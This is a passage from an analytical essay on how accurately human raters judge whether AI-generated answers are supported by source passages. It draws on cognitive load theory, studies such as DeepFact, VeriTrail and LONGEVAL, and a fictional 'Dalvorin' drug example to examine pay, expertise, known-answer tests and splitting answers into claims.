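Pay gives raters another reason to hurry. Median pay in the survey was $15 an hour. About two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who worked the median 29 paid hours a week at the median rate and waited three more hours unpaid would average about $13.60 an hour. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic employees had demanded more job security and fairer pay, and estimated that up to 12,000 people work on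 Google's AI through seven to ten contractors. Conditions probably vary a great deal among so many employers.

Under these conditions a rater may settle for an answer that seems good enough, and sometimes the instructions call for this. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, guidelines for rating Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 told workers in some cases to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. One example in the training documents was about the dose of a blood pressure medicine. In an extreme case, the rater has AI do all the work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a 404 Media report that people OpenAI paid to rate its models had cheated by using AI.

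Raters can make the same mistake by settling for a quick answer or by running out of working memory. A rater who stops at the matching words will accept claim 5, whether the full comparison was too hard or didn't seem worth the time. A clearer layout might help an overloaded rater, but one in a hurry might need more time or a bonus for accuracy instead.

An experiment could separate the two causes by keeping the screen the same and giving some raters extra time and a bonus for each correct verdict on a known-answer item. If most of their errors disappeared, a shortage of working memory would be a poor explanation. If the errors remained, overload would become more plausible, although the raters might also lack the necessary knowledge or have misunderstood the instructions.

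### Better presentation and better verdicts

The theory's evidence on how to present material comes mostly from lessons followed by a test. The test may ask pupils to recall the material (retention) or apply it to a new problem (transfer). Neither kind of test directly measures how well someone can judge a claim while the source passage is in view.

Some teaching techniques improve results on a later test by making the lesson harder. In 1994 Paas and van Merriënboer gave students geometry problems that were either similar or widely varied. Variety increased the load during the lesson, but it also helped students apply what they had learned to new problems if they were studying worked examples, which show a complete solution and leave some working memory free. A developer could vary raters' work by mixing medical, legal and sports claims, but the extra effort would not make their verdict on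 the current claim more accurate.

Classroom techniques therefore differ in how much they could offer a rater:

| Technique | How it helps learners | Likely effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Place sources that depend on each other side by side | Learners spend less effort searching and matching. | Helpful, because the rater has to make the same comparison. |
| Remove repeated material | Learners have less to read. | Uncertain, because a passage that looks repetitive may contain unique evidence. |
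| Vary the practice problems | Learners see what different problems have in common. | Useful in training, but no help with the claim on the screen. |
| Prompt learners to explain each step | Learners process the material more thoroughly. | Possibly helpful if it exposes a missing link, but slower. |
| Ask learners to look away and imagine the solution | Learners with enough knowledge strengthen their memory of it. | Harmful if the rater relies on memory instead of the passages. |

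These are predictions, and only experiments with raters can confirm them. The Dalvorin passages show the risk of removing repetition. Passage D repeats most of passage A, but it is the only passage that mentions drowsiness. If a designer deleted it as redundant, claim 4 would lose its support. Putting related sources together looks more promising, although researchers have not always reproduced the benefit, even in classrooms.

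The difficulty of the claim also limits when a better layout can restore accuracy. In the earlier example, a better layout cut the load from eight units to six, which the rater could just handle. If the claim alone imposed seven units, no layout would be enough. If it imposed only one, the rater could already cope with the poor screen, whose four extraneous units would bring the total to five. Nobody can yet measure these units, but the example shows why a better layout could help with one set of claims but not another.

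### Raters who know the subject

A layout that helps one rater may hinder another. Cognitive load theorists call it the expertise reversal effect when a teaching method helps beginners but loses its advantage, or even does harm, as learners gain knowledge. The standard case is the worked example, which shows a problem with its full solution. Beginners usually learn more from studying one than from attempting the problem, but more advanced learners benefit more from solving problems themselves.

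A beginner needs the example because its steps are new. An advanced learner already has those steps in long-term memory as a schema, but still has to read the example, which adds nothing. Simple material can cause a similar reversal. In experiments that Sweller and colleagues describe, students learning mathematical definitions did better when they had to produce an answer than when they were shown the correct one.

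Suppose the rating screen explained beside claim 5 that poor kidney function can let a medicine build up in the body. A rater without medical training might then notice that it matters which patients were in the trial. A kidney nurse would already know this, so a project that tested the note only on untrained raters could find a clear benefit, then slow down its experts by showing the note to everyone. But the nurse can skip the note, unlike a pupil in an experiment that controls what appears and for how long, so any harm to experts is likely to be smaller than the harm to advanced learners.

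Expertise in a subject should not make every aid redundant. Highlighting the sentence in a trial report that describes the participants could help both the nurse and the untrained rater. An experienced rater with no medical training would have little need for reminders about the labels but would still need the note about kidneys. Projects would therefore have to record raters' knowledge of the subject separately from their experience with the task.

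Job titles are a poor substitute for such a record. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people in better-paid AI training work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised pay for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the highest rate among platforms recruiting for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour, and the lowest was $24. A low advertised rate does not prove that a rater lacks knowledge, but given this range, these projects are unlikely to all recruit people with the same expertise.

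Cognitive load theory doesn't account for one danger of expertise. In the theory, knowledge helps by reducing load, but a rater checking faithfulness must judge only whether the passages support a claim. An expert who knows from elsewhere that the claim is true may fill in the missing evidence from memory and accept the claim. The expert would find the check easy and still get it wrong. Better presentation might not help, because the error comes from using outside evidence, not from having too much to hold in mind.

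### Whether evidence can count against the theory

Critics say that cognitive load researchers often infer load from the results it is meant to explain. If a group of pupils does badly on a test, for example, the researchers conclude that its load was too high. Sweller and colleagues themselves write that in many of the early experiments, researchers did not try to compare load directly. Instead, they counted the theory as supported when a teaching method designed from it improved learning.

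Germane load made the problem worse because researchers could call a high load extraneous when pupils did badly and germane when they did well, so either result fitted the theory. Sweller conceded in 2023 that germane load came from a plausible idea rather than from data, and that it had no consequences of its own for teaching. Theorists who no longer count it as a separate source of load can't use it to explain away a failed prediction, but they can still do so by revising their count of elements after seeing the results.

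Sweller replies to the critics that failed predictions have improved the theory. After worked examples succeeded in algebra, he and his colleagues tried them in geometry and physics and found no benefit. The failures continued for several years and seemed to threaten the whole theory. The researchers eventually concluded that the examples were poorly laid out, with diagrams separated from their explanations, and better layouts restored the benefit. Sweller distinguishes attempts to repeat an experiment exactly from attempts to extend its idea to new material. A failed extension may show that the theory is missing a condition, even if the original result was sound.

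This is a reasonable defence when the new condition leads to a prediction that could fail. Leahy and Sweller's explanation of the reversed speech result led them to predict what shorter spoken text would do, and they tested that prediction. Adding a condition only to excuse an unwelcome result would make the theory harder to refute without making it more accurate.

*Revisiting cognitive load theory* (2020) is more critical, arguing that two lines of research contradict the theory's advice. In studies of productive failure, students attempt a problem before receiving instruction, and in studies of retrieval practice, they recall material instead of rereading it. The article concludes that these findings should make people question the theory's usefulness in medical education and other complex fields. This criticism matters less for raters, because both methods aim at later learning and a rater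 is supposed to consult the passages. But it still weakens any general rule that less load is better.

The theory has a stronger record in its experimental methods. Martella, Lawson and Robinson (2024), in *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research*, examined articles from leading educational psychology journals in 2020 and 2023. Of the 16 articles that dealt centrally with cognitive load theory, 13 randomly assigned participants to conditions. An earlier review had found random assignment in only 20% of empirical educational psychology articles from 2020. The sample of 16 is small, and Martella and colleagues assessed study design, not whether the theory was true. Random assignment can show that one presentation taught pupils more than another, but not that a difference in load was the reason.

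A developer could use the same method to choose between two rating screens without settling the dispute about load. It would assign raters to the screens at random, give both groups the same items with known answers, and compare their verdicts. The reason one screen did better would matter if the developer wanted to apply the result elsewhere. If the better screen works by reducing load, it should help most with claims like number 5 and with raters new to the subject. An equal gain across all claims and raters would suggest another cause, such as raters paying closer attention to an unfamiliar design, in which case the gain might fade as they got used to it.

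## How reliable raters are without help

To find out whether a better screen helps, a developer first needs to know how accurate raters are on an ordinary one, which researchers seldom measure. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 evaluations in which people looked for hallucinations, or content that a model adds without support. Only 22 described any step to control the quality of the raters' work, and just three checked raters against a test set. More of them, 37 of the 64, reported agreement between raters, which the reviewers classed as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. The reviewers suspect that some researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it, so the published figures may make raters look more consistent than they are.

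### Specialists checking reports in their own field

*DeepFact* reports an unusually direct measurement of accuracy. The study recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. Each specialist wrote six research questions, and three AI research tools answered them with long reports. The specialist then picked the report from each tool that they felt most confident about checking. The study sampled about 40 claims from each chosen report, favouring those that were central to its argument and those that an automatic checker had doubted.

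In the first round, the specialists judged these claims without seeing any model's verdict. The researchers had hidden test items with known answers among the claims. To make most of these items, they took a real sentence from a report and planted an error in it. One altered sentence credited each of two papers with the other's finding. Another gave the frequency of a resistance gene as one in 300 bacterial cells instead of about one in 1,000. For the correct items, the researchers chose sentences with a citation and a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the cited source supported the claim. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

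Of the 143 hidden items, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were sound. The specialists judged 87 items (60.8%) correctly. Rejecting every item would have been correct about 84% of the time, but the specialists had no reason to do this because errors were much rarer elsewhere in the batch. Only about 27% of the claims without a planted error were unsupported.

The specialists gave 56 wrong verdicts, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. The lower figure assumes they wrongly rejected all 23 sound items, and the higher figure assumes they judged every sound item correctly. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because the sound items were narrow by design. If the specialists got 18 of the 23 right, for example, they accepted 51 planted errors, or 43%.

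These limits assume that the researchers scored the specialists' verdicts as either supported or unsupported. The form offered three main verdicts, "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory". The researchers probably counted either of the last two as catching an error, because *DeepFact* labels the planted errors simply as unsupported and merges the two negative verdicts when it scores automatic checkers. But it doesn't state this rule for the specialists. If they had to choose the exact negative verdict, some of the 56 mistakes were mix-ups between the two, and the specialists missed fewer planted errors.

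Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the specialists caught 69 of the 120 planted errors (57.5%) and accepted 18 of the 23 sound items (78%). On a batch with 27% unsupported claims, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 73% (0.27 × 57.5% + 0.73 × 78%). Accuracy would be higher only because the batch had a larger share of sound items, which the raters judge correctly more often.

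When the researchers later revealed the hidden items and how they had made them, the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the known answers, so faulty test items don't explain the low score. The specialists could recognise the errors once someone pointed them out, but in the first round they had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The specialists had a harder task than a rater who checks an answer against attached passages, because they had to search the wider literature, and a difficult claim could take hours. A specialist might accept a planted error because a search missed the right paper, a failure that has little to do with working memory. The sample is also small, since 15 reports at three per specialist implies about five people. The 60.8% shows that expertise and a financial incentive don't guarantee accurate checking, but it is a poor estimate of how often raters err with the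 evidence in front of them.

### Mistakes with the evidence in view

An audit in the same study comes closer to that situation. SciFact, a 2020 dataset, pairs scientific claims with research paper abstracts and records which sentences justify each human verdict. *DeepFact* reports that its own automatic checker disagreed with the human verdict on 29 of the 188 claims it was run on, and that in 12 of those 29 cases the recorded sentences did not justify the verdict.

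One of these claims was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The human verdict was "supported", based on an abstract that found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. But the same abstract reported that carriers of a rare mutation had an estimated 2.26 times the odds of the disease, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the possibility that the mutation had no effect. The abstract therefore supported the claim only for common variants.

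The 12 cases are about 6% of the 188 claims. The audit covered only claims where the checker's verdict differed from the human one, so it would have missed any mistake they shared. The auditors had also built the checker, which gave them a reason to side with it. Even so, the CHEK2 case shows how a rater can go wrong with a single short text. The rater has to notice the difference between some variants and all variants, much as a rater checking claim 5 has to distinguish healthy kidneys from diseased ones.

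### What agreement adds

Most other studies of unaided raters measure only agreement. In *VeriTrail*, agreement (alpha) was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for claims on which no rater was unsure, and 0.38 for the rest. *VeriTrail* compares these figures with those from AmbiFC, an earlier project, where alpha was 0.55 for claims with high certainty and 0.21 for those with low certainty. AmbiFC's passages had at most 20 sentences, far less text than the nine or ten articles per claim in *VeriTrail*.

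AmbiFC's raters agreed less than *VeriTrail*'s, even though they had less to read. This suggests that the amount of text isn't the main cause of disagreement, but the projects used different claims and different raters. *VeriTrail* tested candidates on 42 claims, kept four of the six who finished, and gave them detailed feedback twice. This selection and training may have outweighed the effect of the extra reading.

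The *VeriTrail* raters could mark a verdict as uncertain without penalty. The *DeepFact* specialists were confident, so this option would probably not have exposed many of their mistakes. A project that sent only uncertain verdicts to a second rater would miss the mistakes that raters were confident about.

*VeriTrail* also provides some indirect evidence about accuracy. For 79 of its 560 claims, the researchers found matching content that people had already judged faithful in an older dataset. The new labels agreed in 78 cases, which suggests that sound claims were rarely rejected. The comparison doesn't measure how often raters accepted unsupported claims, because it included only content already judged faithful.

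Human and model verdicts can differ considerably even when the screen shows only one sentence and one passage. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, where passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, the human verdicts matched those of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Given how often each used the three labels, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so the kappa is roughly 0.33. The humans chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for only 18%.

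Much of the difficulty may lie in the labels. One sentence stated that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in love as she matured. The passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive" after a break-up. The human judge's label was "no support", and GPT-4o's was "partial support". Both texts are easy to hold in mind, but a reader could still be unsure which label fits.

A second person then rejudged 537 pairs to examine the disagreements, and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the first human judge (0.07). Because the exercise focused on disagreements, 0.07 may be much lower than the usual agreement between two people. Still, the first judge's verdicts were not a reliable standard for measuring the model.

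Agreement among crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online with little training, depends on which workers remain in the sample. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had 420 workers compare pairs of answers based on retrieved passages and judge them on seven qualities, such as coverage and coherence. The researchers left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because workers would have had to compare each answer closely with its passages. The results therefore apply to an easier task than checking faithfulness.

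Average alpha was only 0.19. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Such a model estimates competence from the pattern of verdicts, without known answers. Removing people who often disagree with the rest will raise agreement whether or not they were wrong. If most workers had accepted claim 5, a careful worker who rejected it could have looked incompetent.

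About a fifth of the pairs lacked a clear majority on most of the qualities. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and also failed to agree, with an average alpha of 0.03, so more skill doesn't help much when two answers are nearly equal.

In the *DeepFact* pilot, a second rater from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised their agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Even within research on language models, someone who worked on one branch was slower and made more errors when checking a report on another. Two raters with the same job title may therefore provide much less than two independent checks.

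### Comparing people with models

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared crowd raters with SAFE, a program that splits an answer into single facts and judges each one from web search results. Programs of this kind did badly on harder material. SAFE was right on 55.9% of *DeepFact*'s test claims, slightly less than a program that accepted every claim would have scored, since about 59% of them were supported. Results on short, general facts don't carry over to research reports, and we shouldn't assume that they do for human raters either.

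In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two people judged 100 cited claims from answers about research papers and agreed on 94. An automatic scorer at first matched them on 50 to 54, partly because the software cut off some of the evidence after 1,500 characters. With the full text, it matched them on 65 to 69. The human raters judged roughly 80% of the claims to be supported. Two people who each marked 80% of claims as supported at random would agree on 68%, so the corrected scorer did about as well as chance would suggest.

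In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Three models agreed with the first person on 80% to 90% of about 100 claims, and with the second on 90% to 95% of a separate sample. So a model and a person agreed about as often as two people did. One model, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the first person had accepted. The researchers thought it was applying a stricter rule against overstatement. But the correct answers weren't known, so the person may equally have missed some real overstatements.

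Neither comparison shows whether people or models are more accurate, because both used human verdicts as the standard. Cochran's software error also shows that a fair comparison must give both checkers the same evidence. Otherwise, a model may seem to reason badly when it has not received the relevant passage.

### Using known-answer items

Known-answer items can settle such questions if they are well designed. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), raters with degrees and relevant experience studied model examples, then completed a pilot of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy before the main work. Agreement in the finished dataset was high, with a kappa of 0.79. These raters compared answers with a reference answer and didn't have to search through passages, so their agreement would probably be lower on the Dalvorin task.

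An 80% threshold is demanding only if the test contains enough errors. If 90% of the test claims are sound, a rater who accepts everything scores 90% and passes. A project can avoid this by setting two thresholds, one for the share of unsupported claims caught and one for the share of sound claims accepted. The test also needs to include false combinations like claim 5 among its errors. The 60.8% in *DeepFact* covers several kinds of error, so it doesn't show which kind the specialists missed most.

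A few test items per rater are not enough to show whether the rater is competent. Suppose a rater catches only half of all false combinations and the test contains ten. The rater still has about a one in 18 chance of catching eight or more and looking competent. Planting more errors takes fairly little work because, as *DeepFact* points out, the person who alters a sentence only has to confirm that the change made it wrong, without researching the topic from scratch.

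### Changes over a long session

A rater's accuracy may also fall during a long task, which the figures so far don't reflect. In *DeepFact*'s pilot, in-house raters concentrated well on the first several claims of a report but did worse as they continued. A report could contain hundreds of claims. The researchers responded by sampling claims instead of checking all of them, and by letting raters save their progress and resume later. *DeepFact* gives no figures for the decline, and the later claims may have been harder.

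Gienapp and colleagues found that agreement between workers barely changed during a questionnaire, with an alpha of 0.19 for the first seven pairs of answers and 0.20 for the rest. Each worker saw the pairs in random order, so easier pairs at the end could not have hidden a decline. But a questionnaire took only 25 minutes on average, and the workers' accuracy could have changed even though their agreement didn't.

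For example, suppose two raters check 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, and both accept all the sound ones. Early in the day, each rater has an 80% chance of catching any given error, independently of the other, and they agree on 96.8 claims on average. Late in the day, each has only a 20% chance of catching an error, but they agree on the same number of claims because they now usually both miss an error instead of both catching it. Kappa would fall from about 0.78 to 0.18. But kappa would not show the decline either if both tired raters took the same shortcut.

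In the usual form of cognitive load theory, working memory has the same limits at the hundredth claim as at the first, so the theory gives no reason to expect raters to become less reliable as they check more claims. In 2018, however, Ouhao Chen and colleagues proposed that sustained mental effort temporarily depletes working memory and that rest restores it. They used this to explain why pupils often learn more from lessons separated by breaks. In 2019, Sweller and colleagues listed depletion among the topics the theory still had to develop.

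Psychologists have other explanations for why people miss more errors as they go on. One is vigilance decline, in which attention drifts during long, monotonous watching, even when each item is easy. Raters may also miss errors because they have seen few and come to expect sound claims. Some raters also satisfice, meaning they settle for a check that seems good enough. These explanations lead to different predictions.

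| Explanation | Errors that raters should miss | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted working memory | Mainly false combinations, especially after a run of hard claims | Rest |
| Vigilance decline | Plain fabrications too, even after a run of easy claims | A break or a change of activity |
| Rare errors | All kinds, early or late, whenever recent claims have nearly all been sound | More errors in the batch |
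| Satisficing | Those that a quick look does not reveal | A bonus for accuracy, even without rest |

Mistakes on sound claims can also help show whether raters miss errors because they expect few of them or because their working memory is depleted. People who expect few errors need stronger evidence before they reject a claim, so they miss more errors but reject fewer sound claims. People with depleted working memory find it harder to tell errors from sound claims, so they should make more mistakes of both kinds. Working times are harder to interpret, because raters speed up both when they settle for a good-enough check and when they learn where to find things in a document.

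The specialists' low score in *DeepFact* is unlikely to be due to errors being rare, since about 41% of the claims they checked were unsupported, counting the planted errors. Their pay also depended on the hidden tests, so satisficing is less likely, though still possible. The study didn't separate early verdicts from late ones, so depletion and wandering attention remain possible explanations, as do failed searches and lack of knowledge.

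An experiment could test the explanations by shuffling the claims and placing equal numbers of fabrications and false combinations in each half of the session. Some raters would start with hard claims and others with easy ones. The researchers would also vary the share of errors, the breaks and the bonus independently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 290 planted errors in each half, counted across all raters. If each rater saw ten, five in each half, a single condition would need at least 58 raters.

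### Why rare errors matter more as models improve

Better models make fewer unsupported claims, so raters will see errors less often. Even if raters stay just as accurate, their verdicts become less informative. Suppose a rater catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from a weaker and a stronger model.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
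|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Unsupported claims caught | 160 | 16 |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected | 40 | 49 |
| All rejected claims | 200 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 80% | 25% |

For the weaker model, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out, so the measured error rate is exactly right. For the stronger model, the measured rate is more than three times the true rate. If the developer cut the stronger model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.5% to about 5.8%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for random variation.

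Known-answer items make a correction possible. If c is the share of unsupported claims that raters catch and f is the share of sound claims that they wrongly reject, then

true error rate = (measured error rate − f) / (c − f)

For the stronger model, this gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the rater rejected 6% of sound claims but the developer assumed 5%, the measured rate would be about 7.5% and the corrected rate 3.3% instead of 2%. Estimating f this precisely takes hundreds of sound test items. With 23, as in *DeepFact*, a single verdict changes the estimate by more than four percentage points.

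The correction also assumes that raters catch planted errors as often as real ones. A project that plants many errors to measure c makes errors more common than they are in ordinary work. If raters are more alert when errors are common, the test will overestimate the share they catch in ordinary work. Planting errors at the natural rate avoids this problem, but at a rate of 2% the project would need 5,000 claims to include 100 errors.

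A second check of just the 65 rejected claims can remove many of the false alarms. The four missed errors are among the 935 accepted claims, and nothing on the rating form distinguishes them from the correct claims.

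## Splitting an answer into separate claims

A rater who gives one verdict on a whole answer has to check each claim, remember the results and weigh them up. Splitting leaves the rater with only the checking. A person or a program divides the answer into claims, the rater judges each one against the passages, and a formula combines the verdicts. The simplest formula is the mean of yes-or-no verdicts:

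F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of claims, and each f is 1 if the passages support that claim and 0 if they don't. The Dalvorin answer has five supported claims and one unsupported claim, so F is 5/6, or 0.83. A stricter formula, equivalent to the rule in *HAGRID*, takes the lowest verdict instead of the mean, so the Dalvorin answer scores 0. Users can treat the mean as an estimate of how much of an answer is sound, and use the stricter score to decide whether they can rely on all of it.

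In cognitive load theory, splitting lowers intrinsic load because it changes the question the rater has to answer. A rater who has reached claim 6 no longer needs to keep the first five verdicts in mind. But the load within each claim stays the same, so a rater judging claim 5 still has to keep its four elements in mind at once. The theory therefore predicts that splitting will help raters keep track of a long answer but do less to stop them from accepting a false combination of elements.

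### Parts first, whole afterwards

Splitting an answer into separate claims resembles a teaching method called isolated elements, which is used for material with too many interacting elements for a beginner to hold in mind at once. *Assimilating complex information* (Pollock, Chandler and Sweller, 2002) tested the method. One group first studied the elements one at a time, without the connections between them, and then studied the complete material. A comparison group studied the complete material both times. Novices did better when they started with the isolated elements, but the method made no detectable difference to learners who already knew more about the field.

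Sweller and colleagues explain that the complete material overloaded the comparison group both times. By the second phase, the other learners had the elements in long-term memory and only needed to learn the connections.

In most rating schemes, the rater completes only the first phase, judging isolated claims, and a formula replaces the second look at the whole answer. In the classroom, the first phase deliberately gives up some understanding, which the second phase is supposed to restore. A rater who never returns to the whole answer doesn't regain that understanding.

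A project could add the second phase by asking the rater, after the last claim, whether the answer wrongly combines separate facts or omits an important condition. By then the rater would know the passages fairly well, so this check should be easier than judging the whole answer at the start. The classroom experiments make this plausible, but they measured learning rather than the accuracy of verdicts.

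### The LONGEVAL experiment

Researchers have divided summaries into small units for evaluation since at least 2004. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether this makes raters more consistent. They first surveyed 44 studies in which people had evaluated long summaries. Raters judged the whole summary at once in 37 of these studies and smaller parts in six. The researchers found no study that justified its choice of method.

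Krishna and colleagues then compared the two methods on the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. The summaries averaged just over 200 words, and the sources several thousand. To split the summaries into claims, they cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three raters judged each summary as a whole, and three judged every claim in it. They put all the scores on a 100-point scale and calculated the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary.

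| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings | Spread of mean claim verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The models had copied much of their text from the papers, so the researchers also blocked them from copying runs of six words. In that test, shown in the last row, splitting reduced the spread by only about a fifth. Splitting made the comparison more precise, but both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

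Some raters still struggled when they had to judge only one claim at a time. In a qualifying test, raters judged single claims from story summaries, and half of the claims contained a planted error. Freelancers with professional writing experience got about 90% right, but crowd workers got only 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Judging every claim in a long summary takes time, so Krishna and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if each rater had judged only a random half of the claims. They compared the resulting ranking of the summaries with the ranking from all the claims. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly, was between 0.78 and 0.89. The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from averaging half as many independent verdicts. With 30% or less of the claims, raters of the biomedical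 summaries varied more than raters who had judged each summary as a whole.

Sampling works less well when errors are rare, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. The summaries they tested had plenty of errors, so a random half usually contained some. In the Dalvorin answer, a rater who judges three of the six claims has a 50% chance of skipping claim 5. If three raters each draw their own half, there is a 12.5% chance that all of them skip it, and a 50% chance that at most one judges it, which leaves no second rater to correct a mistake.

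### How much of the gain is arithmetic

The smaller spread in *LONGEVAL* is not direct evidence of lower cognitive load, because the two groups of raters differed in several ways. The whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier project with different raters and a 1-to-100 scale. For the biomedical papers, the researchers hired three new people, two with biomedical doctorates, to rate whole summaries on a scale of a few points. The raters who judged single claims answered yes or no and also saw highlighted sentences in the source.

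Two raters can agree on every fact in a summary and still score it 70 and 85. Their personal scoring habits have less effect when they answer a yes-or-no question about a clause.

Averaging also reduces spread, even if the raters check no better than before. Suppose a rater judges 20 claims and has an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong. The standard deviation of the mean is then

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) = 0.067

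or 6.7 points out of 100, almost exactly the spread for the stories. An error rate of 10% is also realistic. All three raters agreed on 82% of the claims about stories and 74% of those about biomedical papers. If their mistakes were independent, these figures correspond to error rates of about 6% and 10%.

The same rater would be almost useless for a pass-or-fail decision. The chance of judging all 20 claims correctly is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The table compares an answer whose 20 claims are all supported with one that contains a single unsupported claim.

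| | All claims sound | One claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the mean | 90 | 86 |
| Spread of that score | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Chance of passing under the strict rule | 12% | 1.4% |

Under the strict rule, this rater fails 88% of the sound answers. The mean is stable, but it differs by only four points between the two kinds of answer, which is less than the spread. A developer comparing two models over hundreds of answers can tolerate this, because the random errors average out. Neither number is much help to someone deciding whether a particular medical answer is safe to publish, unless the rejected claims are checked a second time.

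Nor does the spread reveal mistakes that all three raters share, such as accepting the same false combination.

Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy only for split judgements. In a separate test of highlighting, raters who saw no highlights judged 93% of claims correctly, but nobody judged the same summaries as a whole. The planted errors were wrong names and reversed statements, which are simpler than claim 5.

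An experiment could separate the effect of reduced cognitive load from the effect of combining claim judgments with a formula. Every rater would decide personally, without a formula, whether the whole answer passes or fails. Half of them would judge each claim first, and the others would go straight to the verdict, with the same total time. If the first group's verdicts matched the known errors more often, splitting would have helped the raters themselves. This design would also test the second phase of the isolated elements method.

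### Do people average in their heads?

Many datasets contain one human verdict per summary, and researchers assume that "faithful" means every sentence passed. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this assumption on four datasets. They had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so they used five language models to judge them, then checked whether the human verdict on each summary followed the mean of the sentence verdicts or the lowest one.

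The mean fitted the human verdicts better for all five models on two datasets and for three of the five on the other two. All five models rejected at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the dataset. A human reviewer examined a sample and found that 50% to 89% of the rejected sentences in each dataset were unfaithful.

The 40% figure is probably too high. It comes from a dataset in which automatic splitting often broke the text into fragments, and the reviewer could not judge more than half of the sampled sentences. The 14% figure comes from a dataset of 20,000 news summaries. Its text was cleaner, and the reviewer confirmed 24 of the 27 rejected sentences.

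Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters under load form an overall impression instead of checking everything. But raters who apply the strict rule and overlook some errors would produce the same pattern. If they miss 30% of unsupported sentences, they will pass 30% of summaries with one such sentence, 9% of those with two and about 3% of those with three. Their verdicts will follow the share of supported sentences, even though they never average. The study gives good reason to doubt that a single "faithful" verdict covers every sentence, but it didn't measure load and cannot show why raters let errors through.

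The same thing seems to happen within sentences. Zhang and colleagues used a model to split sentences that people had judged into about five smaller claims each. All five checking models rejected at least one of these claims in 13.9% of the sentences people had accepted in one dataset, and in 9.8% in another. One sentence, for example, referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. A reviewer examined 20 of these cases and confirmed that splitting had exposed an error people missed in nine of them, but the other 11 were false alarms even though all five models had agreed.

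### What splitting loses

Splitting a claim can remove the error that a rater is supposed to find. Suppose a program divides claim 5 into "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin" and "People have taken 80 mg of Dalvorin a day". Passage C supports the first statement and passage B supports the second. Both pass, and the answer gets a perfect score, because neither statement contains the original mistake of linking that dose to those patients.

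For this reason, a claim has to be large enough to keep together the elements that depend on each other, and smaller claims are not always easier to judge correctly. "The usual dose is 40 mg, and the most common side effect is drowsiness" can safely become two claims, but claim 5 has to stay whole. Splitting at conjunctions and punctuation leaves it whole only because it contains neither. If the answer had said "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin, at 80 mg a day", the comma would have separated the dose from the patients.

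Words such as "because" cause similar trouble. Suppose the answer read, "Patients should take Dalvorin with food because it causes drowsiness." Passage D supports the advice about food and mentions drowsiness, but it doesn't connect them. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, developed a program that identifies relations such as cause, time and comparison, and is meant to preserve them in the claims it writes. It works on one sentence at a time, with a little surrounding text, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss relations that span several sentences.

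Claims also lose context when they are taken out of the answer. A program can replace "he" with a name, but it may choose the wrong person or fail to detect that context is missing. Sometimes the missing context is earlier in the conversation. *VISTA* (2025) describes a few chatbot replies that an older dataset had labelled unverifiable, but that raters could check once they considered the previous dialogue.

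A list of claims shows the rater what an answer contains but not what it leaves out. A shorter answer might say, "Dalvorin prevents migraine in adults. Adults with moderate kidney disease can take it." The passages support both claims, so the answer is entirely faithful. But it omits the kidney test every three months, and a user who relied on it might never have the test. Because the danger here comes from an omission, a rater judging safety has to see the whole answer alongside the user's question.

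### Errors made by the splitter

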